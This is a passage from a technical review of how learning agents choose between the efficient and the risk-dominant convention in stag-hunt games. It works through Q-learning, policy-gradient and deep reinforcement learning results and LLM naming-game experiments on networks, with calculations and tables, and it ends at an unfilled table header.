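### Why stag can win although hare is risk-dominant

We calculated the figures below from Geng and colleagues' formulas, because they did not apply this rule to the running example. With payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 3, stag's score is (1 − 2ε)²/(8ε) and hare's is (3 − 2ε)²/(16 − 8ε).

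| Exploration rate | Stag's score | Hare's score | Selected convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.03 | 0.54 | Stag |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.52 | Stag |
| 13.4% | 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie |
| 20% | 0.23 | 0.47 | Hare |
| 30% | 0.07 | 0.42 | Hare |

Hare is risk-dominant in every row, yet the rule selects stag when exploration is rarer than about 13.4%.

An example with an exploration rate of 10%, a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 200 games shows why. At stag, the lead is 0.8 and typically fluctuates by 0.014. At hare, it is 2.8 and fluctuates by 0.062. Hare's lead is 3.5 times as large, but the noise around it is 4.4 times as large, so hare is easier to leave. The noise at stag is small because a learner that hunts stag in nearly every game measures stag's payoff accurately, and hare's payoff never varies. With more exploration, the copy hunts hare more often, which shrinks stag's lead and adds to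 the noise around it. At an exploration rate of 20%, hare's lead is 4.3 times as large as stag's but its noise is only three times as large, so stag is easier to leave.

A best responder chooses its action based on the number of mistakes. This Q-learner responds only to the average reward, which a few mistakes hardly change when the batch is large and agents are playing stag.

The advantage shows up only over an extremely long time. With the same learning rate and batch size, the learner takes on the order of 10⁴⁴⁸ batches to leave hare and 10⁶⁹⁵ to leave stag. In any experiment, it would still be at whichever convention it started from. The same was true of Ellison's well-mixed population.

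Geng and colleagues did see switches when they simulated a stag hunt with this kind of learner. Agents that began at hare moved to stag sooner when batches were smaller, and stayed at hare when batches were large. But stag was risk-dominant as well as efficient in their game. Two stag players earned 4 each, two hare players earned 1 each, and a hare player earned 2 against a stag player, who got nothing, so R + S is 4 and T + P is 3. At the simulation's exploration rate of 10%, hare's score in this game is only 0.05, about a tenth of its score in the running example. With batches of 64 games and a learning rate of 0.1, the formula implies that leaving hare takes on the order of 10¹³ batches in their game and 10¹⁴³ in the running example.

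### A weaker condition than risk dominance

The main text of *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* says that when exploration is rare, learners spend more time at stag if stag is risk-dominant. This is correct, but the paper's supplement contains a weaker condition. As exploration becomes very rare, the comparison of scores reduces to

(R − T)(R − S) > (P − S)|T − P|.

In a stag hunt, R − S is larger than the difference between T and P. The inequality therefore always holds when stag is risk-dominant, and it can also hold when hare is risk-dominant.

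In both stag hunts that people played on networks, hare is risk-dominant, but the rule selects stag, even at an exploration rate of 10%. In the Karlsruhe game, with payoffs of 90, 10, 60 and 80, the left side is 2,400 and the right side is 1,400. In the game that Antonioni and colleagues used, the two sides are 4 and 2. Hare wins under rare exploration only if its payoff depends heavily on the partner's choice. For example, if two stag players earn 10 each, two hare players earn 5 each, and a hare player earns 9 against a stag player, who gets nothing, then the left side is 10 and the right side is 20. A learner at stag then tries hare so rarely that its estimate of hare becomes noisy too.

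The limiting formula divides by zero when T equals P, as in the running example, so the calculation above uses actual exploration rates. In this case, Stag's score keeps growing as exploration becomes rarer.

### Large batches and single games

The result depends on the learner facing a copy of itself. Two separate learners have different luck, so one may overestimate stag and start hunting it while the other still plays hare. The lone hunter then earns almost nothing until it goes back to hare. The formula leaves out such periods because a copy always switches at the same time as the original.

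It also needs batches large enough to include both actions. At an exploration rate of 10%, a batch of 20 games contains the less favoured action once on average, and more than a third of batches don't contain it at all. Exploring less often strengthens the case for stag but requires even larger batches.

Many Q-learners update after every game instead, and this appears to reverse the result in the running example. Suppose a learner cares only about immediate rewards and has a learning rate of 0.1 and an exploration rate of 10%. Where the convention is stag, it values stag at about 3.8 and hare at 3. If its partner plays hare by mistake three times in a row, its estimate for stag drops to 2.8 and it switches to hare. That happens about once in 8,000 games. Where the convention is hare, the learner values stag at about 0.2, and this estimate rises above 3 only if the learner tries stag 13 times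 in a row and meets a stag player each time. The chance of meeting a stag player in all of any 13 tries is about one in 10¹⁷.

The reversal comes from how the learner treats its rare tries of stag. When it updates after a large batch, it averages a handful of them and gives that noisy average as much weight as an average over hundreds of games. When it updates after every game, the rare tries make its estimate of stag change less often but don't make it noisier. The noise is then equally large at both conventions, so the convention with the smaller lead is easier to overturn. Stag's lead is 0.8 and hare's is 2.8, so hare wins. In games where hare's payoff is constant, stag has the larger lead exactly when R + S > T + P, so risk dominance is again the criterion.

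Simulations of a different game support the idea of comparing leads. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) simulated two separate learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each learner remembers the last round, updates after every round and never stops exploring. Such learners keep switching strategies, so the researchers measured the share of time spent in each. They compared always defecting with "win-stay, lose-shift", which cooperates after both players made the same choice and defects otherwise.

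Their prediction is based on the difference between the estimated values of the best action and the alternative at each resting point. When that difference is small, a random reversal is more likely and the strategy should not last as long. This boundary predicted well whether cooperative strategies would dominate, scoring 0.85 to 0.95 on a measure of classification accuracy where 1 is perfect. Repetition can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so the test covers a choice between a safe equilibrium and a better one, though not on networks.

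Hare can also prevail among simpler reward learners, which keep a probability for each action and raise it when that action earns a high reward. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025) attributes this to the loss an agent suffers when its partner deviates, which is what risk dominance measures.

### Exploration that fades

Designers often have agents explore a lot at first and then gradually less. In practice, this schedule matters more than the long-run comparison of scores, because the starting point determines where agents stay throughout any run of feasible length.

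If an ε-greedy learner in the running example starts by choosing entirely at random, and so do the others, stag yields 2 on average and hare yields 3, so hare becomes its greedy choice. As exploration falls, partners play stag even less often, which lowers stag's average payoff further. By the time exploration is rare enough for Geng and colleagues' rule to select stag, the learner has long since settled on hare, and switching to stag would take an astronomical number of batches.

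Softmax Q-learning, in which agents apply the logit rule to their estimated payoffs, gives the same result. Its "temperature" is 1/β in that rule, so a higher temperature makes choices more random.

Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, studied equations for the average behaviour of such agents. They proved that in games with a potential, which include the stag hunt, play converges to a set of "quantal response equilibria". In such an equilibrium, each agent's choice probabilities are the softmax response to the other's. If both agents play stag with probability x in the running example, x must satisfy

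x = 1 / [1 + e^(−(4x − 3)/temperature)].

Leonardos and Piliouras proved that no equilibrium of this kind has x between one half and the threshold share, here three quarters. The reason is simple. If a partner plays stag less than three quarters of the time, hare pays more, so a softmax agent plays stag less than half the time. Agents that start from random play and cool slowly therefore cannot cross over to stag. By our calculation, their path looks like this:

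| Temperature | Chance of stag on the path from random play | Chance of stag at the equilibrium near all-stag |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 50% | No such equilibrium |
| 3.5 | 40% | No such equilibrium |
| 1.6 | 20% | No such equilibrium |
| 0.95 | 5% | No such equilibrium |
| 0.25 | Less than 0.001% | 97% |

An equilibrium where agents mostly play stag exists only at temperatures below about 0.28. Just below that threshold, agents in this equilibrium still play stag about 92% of the time. At a slightly higtemperature, their mistakes make stag less attractive, so they choose hare more often, which makes stag less attractive still, until almost everyone plays hare. Lowering the temperature again doesn't bring stag back, because learning from that point leads to hare even at the lower temperature.

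Leonardos and Piliouras showed this kind of collapse in a stag hunt where two stag players earn 3 each and two hare players earn 1.5 each. When the choices differ, the hare player earns 2 and the stag player earns nothing. Hare is risk-dominant, since stag earns more on average only if the other player chooses it more than 60% of the time. The agents began close to stag, explored more, then explored less, and ended at hare. This happened even if only one of the two agents explored enough.

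The same cycle helps in games where one convention is both efficient and risk-dominant, because a period of high exploration moves agents stuck at the worse convention to the better one. Leonardos and Piliouras proved that exploration can raise or lower the agents' payoffs by an arbitrarily large factor, depending on the game. The effect a designer can expect from extra exploration therefore depends on whether the safe convention is also the efficient one.

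For this same stag hunt, Geng and colleagues' formula favours stag at low, fixed exploration rates. The two results are compatible because the agents switch conventions for different reasons. In Geng and colleagues' model, random errors in the estimates eventually make the learner switch. Leonardos and Piliouras's equations contain no such errors, and agents leave stag only when exploration removes the equilibrium there. Their agents also learn about both actions at once. In the related update that Leonte and colleagues use, each action's estimate moves in every round towards what the action would have earned on average, even if the agent didn't take it. These agents are therefore better informed than an ordinary Q-learner and closer to Ellison's players.

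### Exploring more when rewards are low

A learning rule can also be designed so that agents settle on stag in the long run. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, studied agents that hold beliefs about how others play and respond to them nearly optimally. Their model covers games whose state may change over time, including a repeated stag hunt, which has only one state.

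The agents play many rounds without changing their policies. Each then tests, with some probability, whether the others' behaviour fits its belief. If the test fails, the agent draws a new belief at random. If the test succeeds, the agent usually keeps its belief, but draws a new one with probability ξ^f(V), where ξ is a small number, V is the total reward the agent expects and f is an increasing function. An agent that expects higher rewards is therefore less likely to explore.

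Wang and Wu proved that, under suitable conditions and if all agents use the same f, the stochastically stable outcomes are approximate equilibria that maximize the worst-off agent's payoff. In the running example, the worst-off agent earns 4 per round at stag and 3 at hare, so stag should be the stochastically stable outcome under these conditions.

When two agents both play hare, one of them may explore, draw the belief that its partner plays stag, and start to play stag itself. The partner's belief then fails its test, so the partner draws a new belief and may switch to stag too. A single exploration can therefore move the pair from hare to stag, or from stag back to hare. This means the threshold share does not protect hare, and agents settle on the convention where they explore less often. If ξ is 0.01 and f turns the total rewards into exponents of 3 and 4, agents explore once in a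 million tests at hare and once in 100 million at stag.

The mistakes here depend on the convention, as in Bergin and Lipman's work. Even large differences in mistake rates could not sustain stag on Ellison's ring of 100 players. Such differences can sustain it here because Wang and Wu's agents react to a failed test by guessing again, whereas a best responder would respond to what it saw. An ordinary Q-learner with a fixed exploration rate does neither, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

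### Q-learners on networks

In the equations for softmax learning, the network makes little difference if all agents start alike and have the same number of neighbours. An agent that adds up the rewards from four neighbours behaves as if it had one neighbour and a quarter of the temperature. Agents that start with random play therefore learn to play hare on a ring, a lattice or a random regular network. The arrangement of links can matter only once agents differ, either by chance or because they started differently.

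Leonte and colleagues asked how much exploration guarantees that a network of softmax learners reaches the same equilibrium from any starting point, so that history cannot lock the agents in. The required exploration, set by the softmax temperature, rises with the number of neighbours, so sparse networks need less than dense ones. In their simulations of one game on random networks, learning settled at temperatures below 2 with more than 150 agents when each pair had a 5% chance of a link. With a 75% chance, it could fail to settle with only 25 agents.

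Those simulations used games in which learning tends to cycle, not stag hunts, but the general condition also covers the running example. On a regular network, it requires a temperature of about 10 per neighbour. Agents at that temperature play stag about 47% of the time, so the single outcome that the condition guarantees is close to random play. The equilibrium in which everyone mostly plays stag disappears at a much lower temperature, 0.28 per neighbour. Exploration strong enough to meet the condition would therefore stop a population's history from determining its outcome, and lowering the temperature again would then lead the population to hare.

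In *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) modelled how differences between agents change over time, with a very large population at each node of a network. Each agent tracks how much better each action would have done than its actual play, and chooses by softmax. The differences among agents shrink over time, and play comes to resemble softmax Q-learning. In games with several equilibria, simulations suggested that the agents' initial diversity may influence which one they reach.

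Earlier, in the 2000s, Sandip Sen and Stéphane Airiau simulated populations of reinforcement learners that met at random and had to agree on a rule, such as which side of the road to drive on. Daniel Villatoro and Sen later compared different networks. These studies mostly used games in which the conventions were equally good, so the results concern whether and how fast agents agree, not whether they choose safety over efficiency.

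Earlier models mostly described two agents or an infinite well-mixed population. Chu et al. (2022), in *A Formal Model for Multiagent Q-Learning Dynamics on Regular Graphs*, came closer to Ellison's setting by deriving equations for Q-learners that interact only with their neighbours on a regular network. The equations matched simulations on several such networks. Liu, Jiang and colleagues, in *A formal model for multiagent Q-learning on graphs*, extended the approach by combining averages over the population with counts of the possible arrangements of neighbours.

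Local interaction can change the result as well as the speed. Leung et al. (2022), in *Modelling the Dynamics of Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, found that a population with limited interaction and incomplete information can converge to a qualitatively different outcome than one where everyone has complete information and interacts with everyone else. Each agent in their model meets a few opponents, drawn at random each time, so no lasting border can form between stag and hare players. The finding is therefore more relevant to Robson and Vega-Redondo's lucky meetings than to Ellison's spread from neighbour to neighbour.

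Geng and colleagues suggest that a network can also affect Q-learners through the noise in their estimates. An agent with more neighbours plays more games between updates, so its batches are larger and its estimates less noisy. In a public goods game on networks, they found that agents starting from defection learned to cooperate sooner when they had fewer neighbours. Ellison's players also change convention faster with few neighbours, but they do so because it takes fewer mistakes to change their best reply. The noise in Q-learners' estimates could speed up departures from stag as well as from hare.

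Ellison's mechanism may still work among Q-learners that update after every period. Suppose everyone on a ring plays stag, with a learning rate of 0.1 and an exploration rate of 10%. If one agent's neighbours make several mistakes close together, its estimate of stag can fall below 6, and it switches to hare. It then takes about 20 periods on average to try stag again. Meanwhile, its neighbours earn only 4 from stag, and they switch after about seven periods. One agent's switch can thus spread hare along the ring. In a well-mixed population of 100, a single switch would barely lower anyone else's reward.

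Geng and colleagues simulated 100 Q-learners playing a stag hunt on random regular networks of degree two, four and eight. Every agent started at hare, and the learning and exploration rates were the same as in this example, but the payoffs differed. Two stag players earned 8 each and two hare players earned 1 each. When a hare player met a stag player, the hare player earned 2 and the stag player earned nothing. R + S is 8 and T + P is 3, so stag is again risk-dominant. The threshold share is only one seventh, so one stag neighbour is enough to make stag the best reply for an agent with two or four neighbours. Best responders would also spread stag in this game, so it can't be used to tell a preference for efficiency from a preference for safety.

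## Training experiments with policy gradients and deep reinforcement learning

Policy-gradient agents, unlike Q-learners, adjust their action probabilities directly, in small steps after each batch of games. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network often computes these probabilities from the agent's observations, and training adjusts the network's weights in the same way.

### Why even odds lead to hare

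Suppose an agent in the running example plays stag with probability x and its partner plays stag with probability y. Stag then pays the agent 4y on average and hare pays 3, so the agent's expected reward is

J = x × 4y + (1 − x) × 3.

The policy gradient is the rate at which J changes as x rises:

dJ/dx = 4y − 3.

This is positive only when y is above three quarters, which is also the threshold share for a best responder. But a best responder switches immediately to the better action, while a gradient learner takes a small step towards it.

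If both agents start by playing stag half the time, each has a gradient of −1, so both play stag a little less often. This makes stag even less attractive to the other agent, and the decline speeds up. With a learning rate of 0.1, each agent's probability of playing stag falls from 50% to 40%, 26%, 6% and then zero.

When agents play both actions with equal probability, the gradient in any two-action game of this kind is ½[(R + S) − (T + P)]. Gradient learners that start there therefore always move towards the risk-dominant action. They reach it because of their starting point, and neither mistakes nor a network is needed.

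When two agents start with different probabilities of playing stag, learning can move those probabilities in opposite directions. If one plays stag 90% of the time and the other 50%, the first becomes less likely to play stag and the second more likely. Their two gradients add up to 4(x + y) − 6, where x and y are their probabilities of playing stag, so the pair reaches stag if their starting probabilities add up to more than 1.5, and hare if they add up to less. In this example they add up to 1.4, so the pair ends at hare. If both starting probabilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the pair reaches stag one time in eight.

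Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, proved an upper limit on this chance. Let ε be the ratio of what a player loses by leaving stag to what it loses by leaving hare, or (R − T)/(P − S). The chance of reaching stag from uniformly random starts is then at most

1 − 1/(1 + ε)².

In the running example, ε is one third and the limit is 44%. The limit is well above one in eight because it excludes only starts where both agents are below the threshold share, and many pairs with one agent above the threshold also end at hare.

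Tang and colleagues also trained agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. Two stag players earned 4 each and two hare players earned 1 each. A hare player earned 3 against a stag player, who paid a penalty for hunting alone. The last column of this table is our calculation for agents that follow the exact gradient:

| Payoff for hunting stag alone | Threshold share | Upper limit on reaching stag | Calculated chance of reaching stag |
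|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 86% | 27% | 4% |
| −20 | 95% | 9% | 0.4% |
| −50 | 98% | 4% | 0.07% |
| −100 | 99% | 2% | 0.02% |

In ten PPO runs per game, the agents rarely reached stag, and did so less often as the penalty grew. Hare is risk-dominant in all four games, so the safe choice and the efficient choice do differ in these runs.

### Finding stag by changing the game

Because the starting point matters, designers can help agents by training them on a different game first. Tang and colleagues trained many pairs on versions of a game with randomly altered payoffs, then tested each pair on the original payoffs and trained the best one further. They proved that, for any stag hunt, training on N altered games has a probability of at least 1 − 0.6^N of producing a pair that plays stag, or at least 99.4% for ten games. Some of the altered payoffs make stag easy to learn, and once both agents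 play it, the original payoffs give them a reason to continue.

The method also worked in Monster-Hunt, which two agents play on a 5 × 5 grid. They earn 5 points each for catching a monster together and 2 for eating an apple, and lose 2 for meeting the monster alone. Pairs trained with altered rewards learned to meet first and then hunt the monster. Training the same number of pairs on the original rewards gave significantly lower payoffs, as did several methods that encourage agents to explore. More exploration doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because an agent that tries hunting while its partner is still collecting apples only learns that hunting loses points.

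Tang and colleagues also used a simplified version of the online game Agar.io, in which two players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Under ordinary training, the agents sometimes cooperated at first. Then one accidentally attacked the other and gained a large reward, and eventually they stayed apart and hunted alone. The attack resembles a mistake that destroys a convention, except that the attacker gained from it, while a player who stops hunting stag in a stag hunt loses.

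### Rewarding agents for their partners' payoffs

An earlier approach changes the reward an agent learns from. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, trained agents that gave equal weight to their own and their partner's rewards. In the running example, such an agent values stag together at 4, hare together at 3 and a mismatch at 1.5, whether it plays stag or hare. Its threshold share falls from 75% to 37.5%, so it learns to play stag when its partner is equally likely to play either.

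If both agents are prosocial in this way, both learn to play stag. If only one is, it starts to play stag more often while its selfish partner plays it less often, and the outcome depends on which agent changes faster. By our calculation, the prosocial agent in the running example is playing stag only about 53% of the time when its partner drops below 37.5%, and both then move to hare. When a hare's value doesn't depend on the partner and both agents start by playing stag half the time, one prosocial agent is enough to bring both to stag only if the selfish threshold share is below two thirds.

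Peysakhovich and Lerer trained policy-gradient agents in a game where two stag hunters got 2 each, hunting hare always gave 1, and the payoff for hunting stag alone varied. Selfish pairs did worse as that payoff fell. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, though it did not guarantee that the pair would hunt stag. The agents started from random policies instead of exactly even odds, so some pairs started with better chances than in our calculation.

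They also tested groups of five on two networks, with each agent playing the same action against all its neighbours, as in Ellison's model. On a star, where four agents are linked only to a central one, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that everyone ended up playing stag. On a complete network, where every agent is linked to every other, one prosocial agent had little influence. This makes sense because the outer agents on a star respond only to the centre, while each agent on the complete network responds to four others. Neither network is large enough to show a convention spreading over several steps.

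Agents in a two-action game can hunt stag by chance, but in richer games they may first have to learn how. In one of Peysakhovich and Lerer's grid games, a stag chased the nearest agent and hurt any agent that met it alone. A single prosocial agent helped little, since the agent being chased usually ran into the stag before its partner arrived. When the stag ran away instead, the agents never learned to hunt it, even with fairly large penalties for meeting it alone, because they rarely stepped on it at the same moment. Agents can therefore settle on hunting hare because they never discover how to hunt stag, rather than because they find it too risky.

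Designers can also let selfish agents share rewards voluntarily. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) let each agent give away part of its reward. Giving only lowers the giver's own reward, so no equilibrium of a single round includes a gift. But early in training, gifts make it less risky to hunt stag alone, and agents learned to hunt stag together more often with gifts than without.

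### Actions that fail with an untrained partner

Researchers who train agents together use the term "relative overgeneralization" for the drift toward a safe action by agents that start with even odds of choosing each one. An agent judges each action by its average result against everything its partner currently does. An action that works fairly well with any partner therefore looks better than one that works best with the right partner but badly with the others.

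*Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) traces this process in a stag hunt with payoffs R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 2. Against an untrained partner that picks at random, stag has an average payoff of 2 and hare 2.5, so policy-gradient training favours hare from the first update. Hare is again risk-dominant, because T + P is 5 and R + S is only 4.

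The Pareto Actor-Critic algorithm judges each action as if the partner would respond in the way that is best for the agent. Stag is then worth 4 and hare 3, so the agent learns to play stag even while its partner is still playing hare. This assumption makes sense only if both agents most prefer the same outcome, as they do in a stag hunt.

The algorithm was the only one of eight to find the best outcome in all three of the matrix games on which Christianos and colleagues compared them. One of these is the Climbing game, in which two agents receive the same reward:

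| Reward to both agents | Second agent plays A | Second agent plays B | Second agent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent plays A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| First agent plays B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| First agent plays C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The agents earn the highest reward when both play A. But with a partner that acts at random, A averages about −6, while C averages 3.7 for the first agent and 1.7 for the second. Agents trained with two standard policy-gradient methods, one of them a version of PPO, settled on a worse outcome than both playing A.

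The same two methods learned to get the best outcome, 10, in the Penalty game, although random play should have steered them away from it even more strongly. This game has two risky actions and a safe one. The agents get 10 if they choose different risky actions, −100 if they choose the same risky action, 2 if both choose the safe action, and nothing otherwise. Against a random partner, each risky action averages −30 and the safe one 0.7. Average payoffs at the start therefore don't always predict which outcome these algorithms learn.

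Pareto Actor-Critic needs more information than Ellison's players or ordinary policy-gradient agents. During training, it estimates a value for every combination of the agents' actions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Christianos and colleagues built an approximate version that adds up values for pairs of agents. This version failed to find the best outcome in a three-agent Climbing game, where the highest reward requires all three to cooperate.

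### Choosing the rule that selects the convention

Zhang, Zardini and colleagues (2024) showed in *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that designers can determine which convention is stochastically stable by choosing the learning rule. In their framework, a "critic" estimates the long-run value of each combination of actions, and an "actor" applies the chosen rule to those values as if they were payoffs in a one-round game. Zhang and colleagues proved that the rule favours the same kind of equilibrium in games with several stages as in games with one.

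One experiment used a two-stage stag hunt in which two players had to choose stag in both stages to earn 3.75 each. A hare was easier to catch but paid each player 1 if they shared it, and hunting hare was the risk-dominant convention. Across 100 runs of 10,000 updates each, log-linear learning led to hare, while a rule designed by Marden and colleagues led to stag.

Under Marden and colleagues' rule, each agent is either content or discontent. A content agent almost always repeats its action, and a discontent one picks at random. Whenever anyone's action changes, each agent ends up content with probability ε^(1 − r), where r is its reward on a scale from 0 to 1. If we divide the running example's payoffs by 4 and set ε to 0.01, two agents that happen to pick stag are certain to be content. Two that pick hare are both content only one time in ten, so usually at least one keeps picking at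 random.

All runs started with uniform policies, which put stag at a disadvantage, so the log-linear runs don't show that mistakes brought the agents to hare. The runs that reached stag are more informative because the rule had to overcome that disadvantage. But the rule works only if agents observe each other's actions, and Zhang and colleagues do not prove how long it takes.

Another possibility is to change how agents respond to risk. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, trained two agents on a 9 × 9 grid, where they collected resources and then met to play a stag hunt. Lower values of a setting called τ made the agents more risk-averse. They settled on stag and earned about 60 between them when τ was 0.5 or above, but settled on hare and earned about 20 when it was 0.05 or below.

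When Gonzales and colleagues later made one partner act unpredictably, the cautious agents kept most of their reward, while pairs that relied on hunting stag lost much of theirs.

However, the payoffs were 4, 0, 2 and 2, so neither stag nor hare was risk-dominant. The experiment shows that caution can determine the choice in such a tie, but not that a less cautious agent would choose stag when hare is risk-dominant. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) uses payoffs of 3, 0, 2 and 1, which also produce a tie.

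At each step, Gonzales and colleagues' algorithm used both agents' estimated payoffs to calculate an equilibrium for the pair, so these agents also didn't learn separately by policy gradient. The switch from stag to hare therefore depends on both the agents' experience and how the algorithm calculates that equilibrium.

### A border between gradient learners

Nearly all these stag hunts involve two agents and no network, so they don't test Ellison's argument about neighbours. We can use the policy gradient to calculate what should happen at a border, but no training run described here confirms the result.

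Take an agent on a ring that always plays the same way with both its neighbours, who play stag with probabilities y₁ and y₂. Its gradient is the sum of the gradients from the two games:

dJ/dx = 4(y₁ + y₂) − 6.

If one neighbour always plays stag and the other always plays hare, this equals −2. The agent therefore learns to play hare, which is also the best response. A hare player on the other side of the border has the same gradient and keeps playing hare.

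The next agent in the stag run has one neighbour that always plays stag, so its gradient turns negative once the border agent plays stag less than half the time. It then starts to learn hare too, and the agent beyond it follows. Hare spreads along the ring as it does among Ellison's players, but gradually. Averaging the rewards from the two neighbours instead of adding them would change the speed but not the direction.

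The spread could be very slow, because policy-gradient agents usually don't adjust x directly. They adjust a preference for stag, z, which a softmax function turns into a probability. With two actions, x = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the gradient for z is

dJ/dz = x(1 − x)[4(y₁ + y₂) − 6].

The factor x(1 − x) is a quarter at even odds but only about 0.0001 when the agent plays stag 99.99% of the time. An agent that is nearly certain of its action therefore barely moves, even when the other action pays much more. The table shows how long the border agent takes to change if it follows the exact gradient with a learning rate of 0.1 and its neighbours don't change:

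| Border agent's initial chance of playing stag | Updates until it plays stag less than half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 66 |
| 99% | 540 |
| 99.9% | 5,100 |
| 99.99% | 50,000 |

A best responder needs one update. Many training programs, including Peysakhovich and Lerer's, use an optimiser called Adam, which takes larger steps when gradients have been small. This would shorten the longer waits considerably. But a real agent must also estimate the gradient from the games it plays, and one that plays stag 99.99% of the time tries hare only about once in 10,000 games.

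### What would start the spread

Ellison's argument also needs something to create the first border, which is less likely to happen with gradient learners. If everyone on the ring plays stag 99% of the time, each agent's gradient is 1.92, so training makes stag even more likely and mistakes rarer, whereas Ellison's argument assumes a fixed mistake rate.

The mistakes that do occur have little effect on a gradient learner, whereas one neighbour's mistake is enough to make a best responder switch. Suppose a gradient learner updates after every game, with a learning rate of 0.1, and compares each reward with its average reward. One game in which both neighbours play hare lowers its stag probability from 99% by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Large batches reduce the effect of such a game further. Hare can take over only if a long series of unlucky games changes some agent's policy,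 and this becomes less likely as policies become more certain.

Designers often add an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping actions random, to stop agents from becoming certain too early. Its weight has the same effect on where policies settle as the temperature in softmax Q-learning. On the ring, a weight of about 0.42 would keep the mistake rate at 1%, but at a weight of 0.01, mistakes would be too rare to occur in any training run. At weights above about 0.56, all agents shift to hare together, with no border between stag and hare players, as softmax Q-learners do when their temperature is too high.

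A ring of gradient learners that starts at stag could therefore stay there throughout training, even though hare would spread if a few neighbouring agents adopted it. An experimenter could test these two claims separately by starting some rings with every agent playing stag and others with a few neighbouring agents playing hare.

### One network for every agent

Designers often save computation by having all agents share one set of weights, though Christianos and colleagues gave each agent its own. If agents that share weights also receive the same observations, they all have the same probability of playing stag. Their individual choices can still differ by chance, but any lasting change in the policy affects every agent at once. Two neighbours therefore cannot learn to play hare while the rest of the ring continues to play stag, so the border between hare and stag players that Ellison's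 argument needs does not form.

The whole population then behaves like one agent playing against copies of itself. If each copy learns from its own reward and treats the others as fixed, the gradient per partner is 4x − 3, so a population that starts at even odds still learns to choose hare. If the program also pools everyone's rewards, training raises the average reward, 4x² + 3(1 − x), whose gradient is 8x − 3. This is positive once x is above 37.5%, so the same starting point now leads to stag, for the same reason as when both agents are prosocial.

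Agents that share weights can still act differently if they observe different things. If each agent sees its neighbours' last actions, a shared policy can learn to play stag next to stag players and hare next to hare players. A border between stag and hare regions can then exist, and whether it moves depends on what the policy has learned to do when an agent has neighbours of both kinds.

Observations matter even more once training stops, because the weights no longer change. An agent that doesn't observe recent play will keep the same stag probability however many of its neighbours play hare. If agents do observe recent play, they can still respond to it, so hare could spread without further learning.

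## Language models forming conventions on networks

Most experiments on whether language models form conventions use the naming game, which Luc Steels introduced in the 1990s to study how a shared vocabulary can arise without central planning.

In the classical version, simple programs meet in pairs, and one says a word from its list. If the word is on the listener's list, both delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds it. In most versions for language models, two agents each choose a word at the same time and score points if the words match.

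The reward is the same whichever word agents agree on, so the game cannot test a choice between safety and efficiency. The threshold share between two words is exactly one half, so on Ellison's ring nothing would push the border between them in either direction. The game can still show how networks and memory affect agreement, and how hard it is to overturn a convention.

### Agreement among 24 agents

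In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the game with 24 well-mixed agents and ten letters. Each prompt contained the payoffs, the agent's last five interactions and an instruction to maximise its own points, but did not mention a population. The agents ran on three generations of Llama or on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and came to agree on one letter with every model. All but the Llama 2 populations did so within about 15 population-wide rounds. Groups of 200 agreed about as quickly.

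Some letters won more often than others, even when agents showed no preference at first. Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M picked M 50.8% of the time on their first turn, which is consistent with chance, but favoured M by their third turn. Agents that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. Agents with the same history but the letters swapped chose Q only 45% of the time. The model therefore treated two equivalent histories differently, and interaction turned this difference into a group-wide preference.

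This bias makes the favoured word something like a risk-dominant option, although the bias comes from the model and not from the payoffs. Flint Ashery and colleagues call the favoured word "strong" and the other "weak".

### Do the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubted that these conventions were spontaneous. They noted that the simulation code pruned an agent's words after a match, making it trivial for the agent to repeat the matched word. They also suspected that the models recognised the game and reproduced what their training data contained about it. To test this, they described the rules to 14 models and asked what the setup resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match is to repeat the matched word. Fewer could predict that the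 whole group would converge.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, argued that agents who always stuck with their first successful word would prevent wider agreement, because different pairs start with different words. They also asked the models whether the game involved one partner or a whole population. The models always answered one partner, so they were probably not following a remembered account of how populations converge. A memorised script also wouldn't explain why some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned an established letter for the other one without outside pressure.

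The pruning objection has less force against later experiments, in which agents saw all their recent interactions, including the mismatches. The objection about training data matters little for the effects of networks and memory, because repeating successful words spreads conventions in the same way whether the model read about that rule or worked it out. The model also can't have learned from a textbook which word should win, since every word has the same payoff. In games where one option is better and another is safer, training data could influence which one the model chooses.

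### Sixteen agents with three neighbours each

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran the game on eight networks with three memory lengths, 18 times for each combination, for a total of 432 runs. Every agent had three neighbours. Four networks were "decentralized", with short paths and little clustering, and the other four were "centralized", with longer paths and often tightly linked clusters. In each round, one randomly chosen pair of neighbours played, so an agent played about 200 times in a run.

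| Network | Interactions remembered | Matches in the last 50 rounds | Rounds until the run settled |
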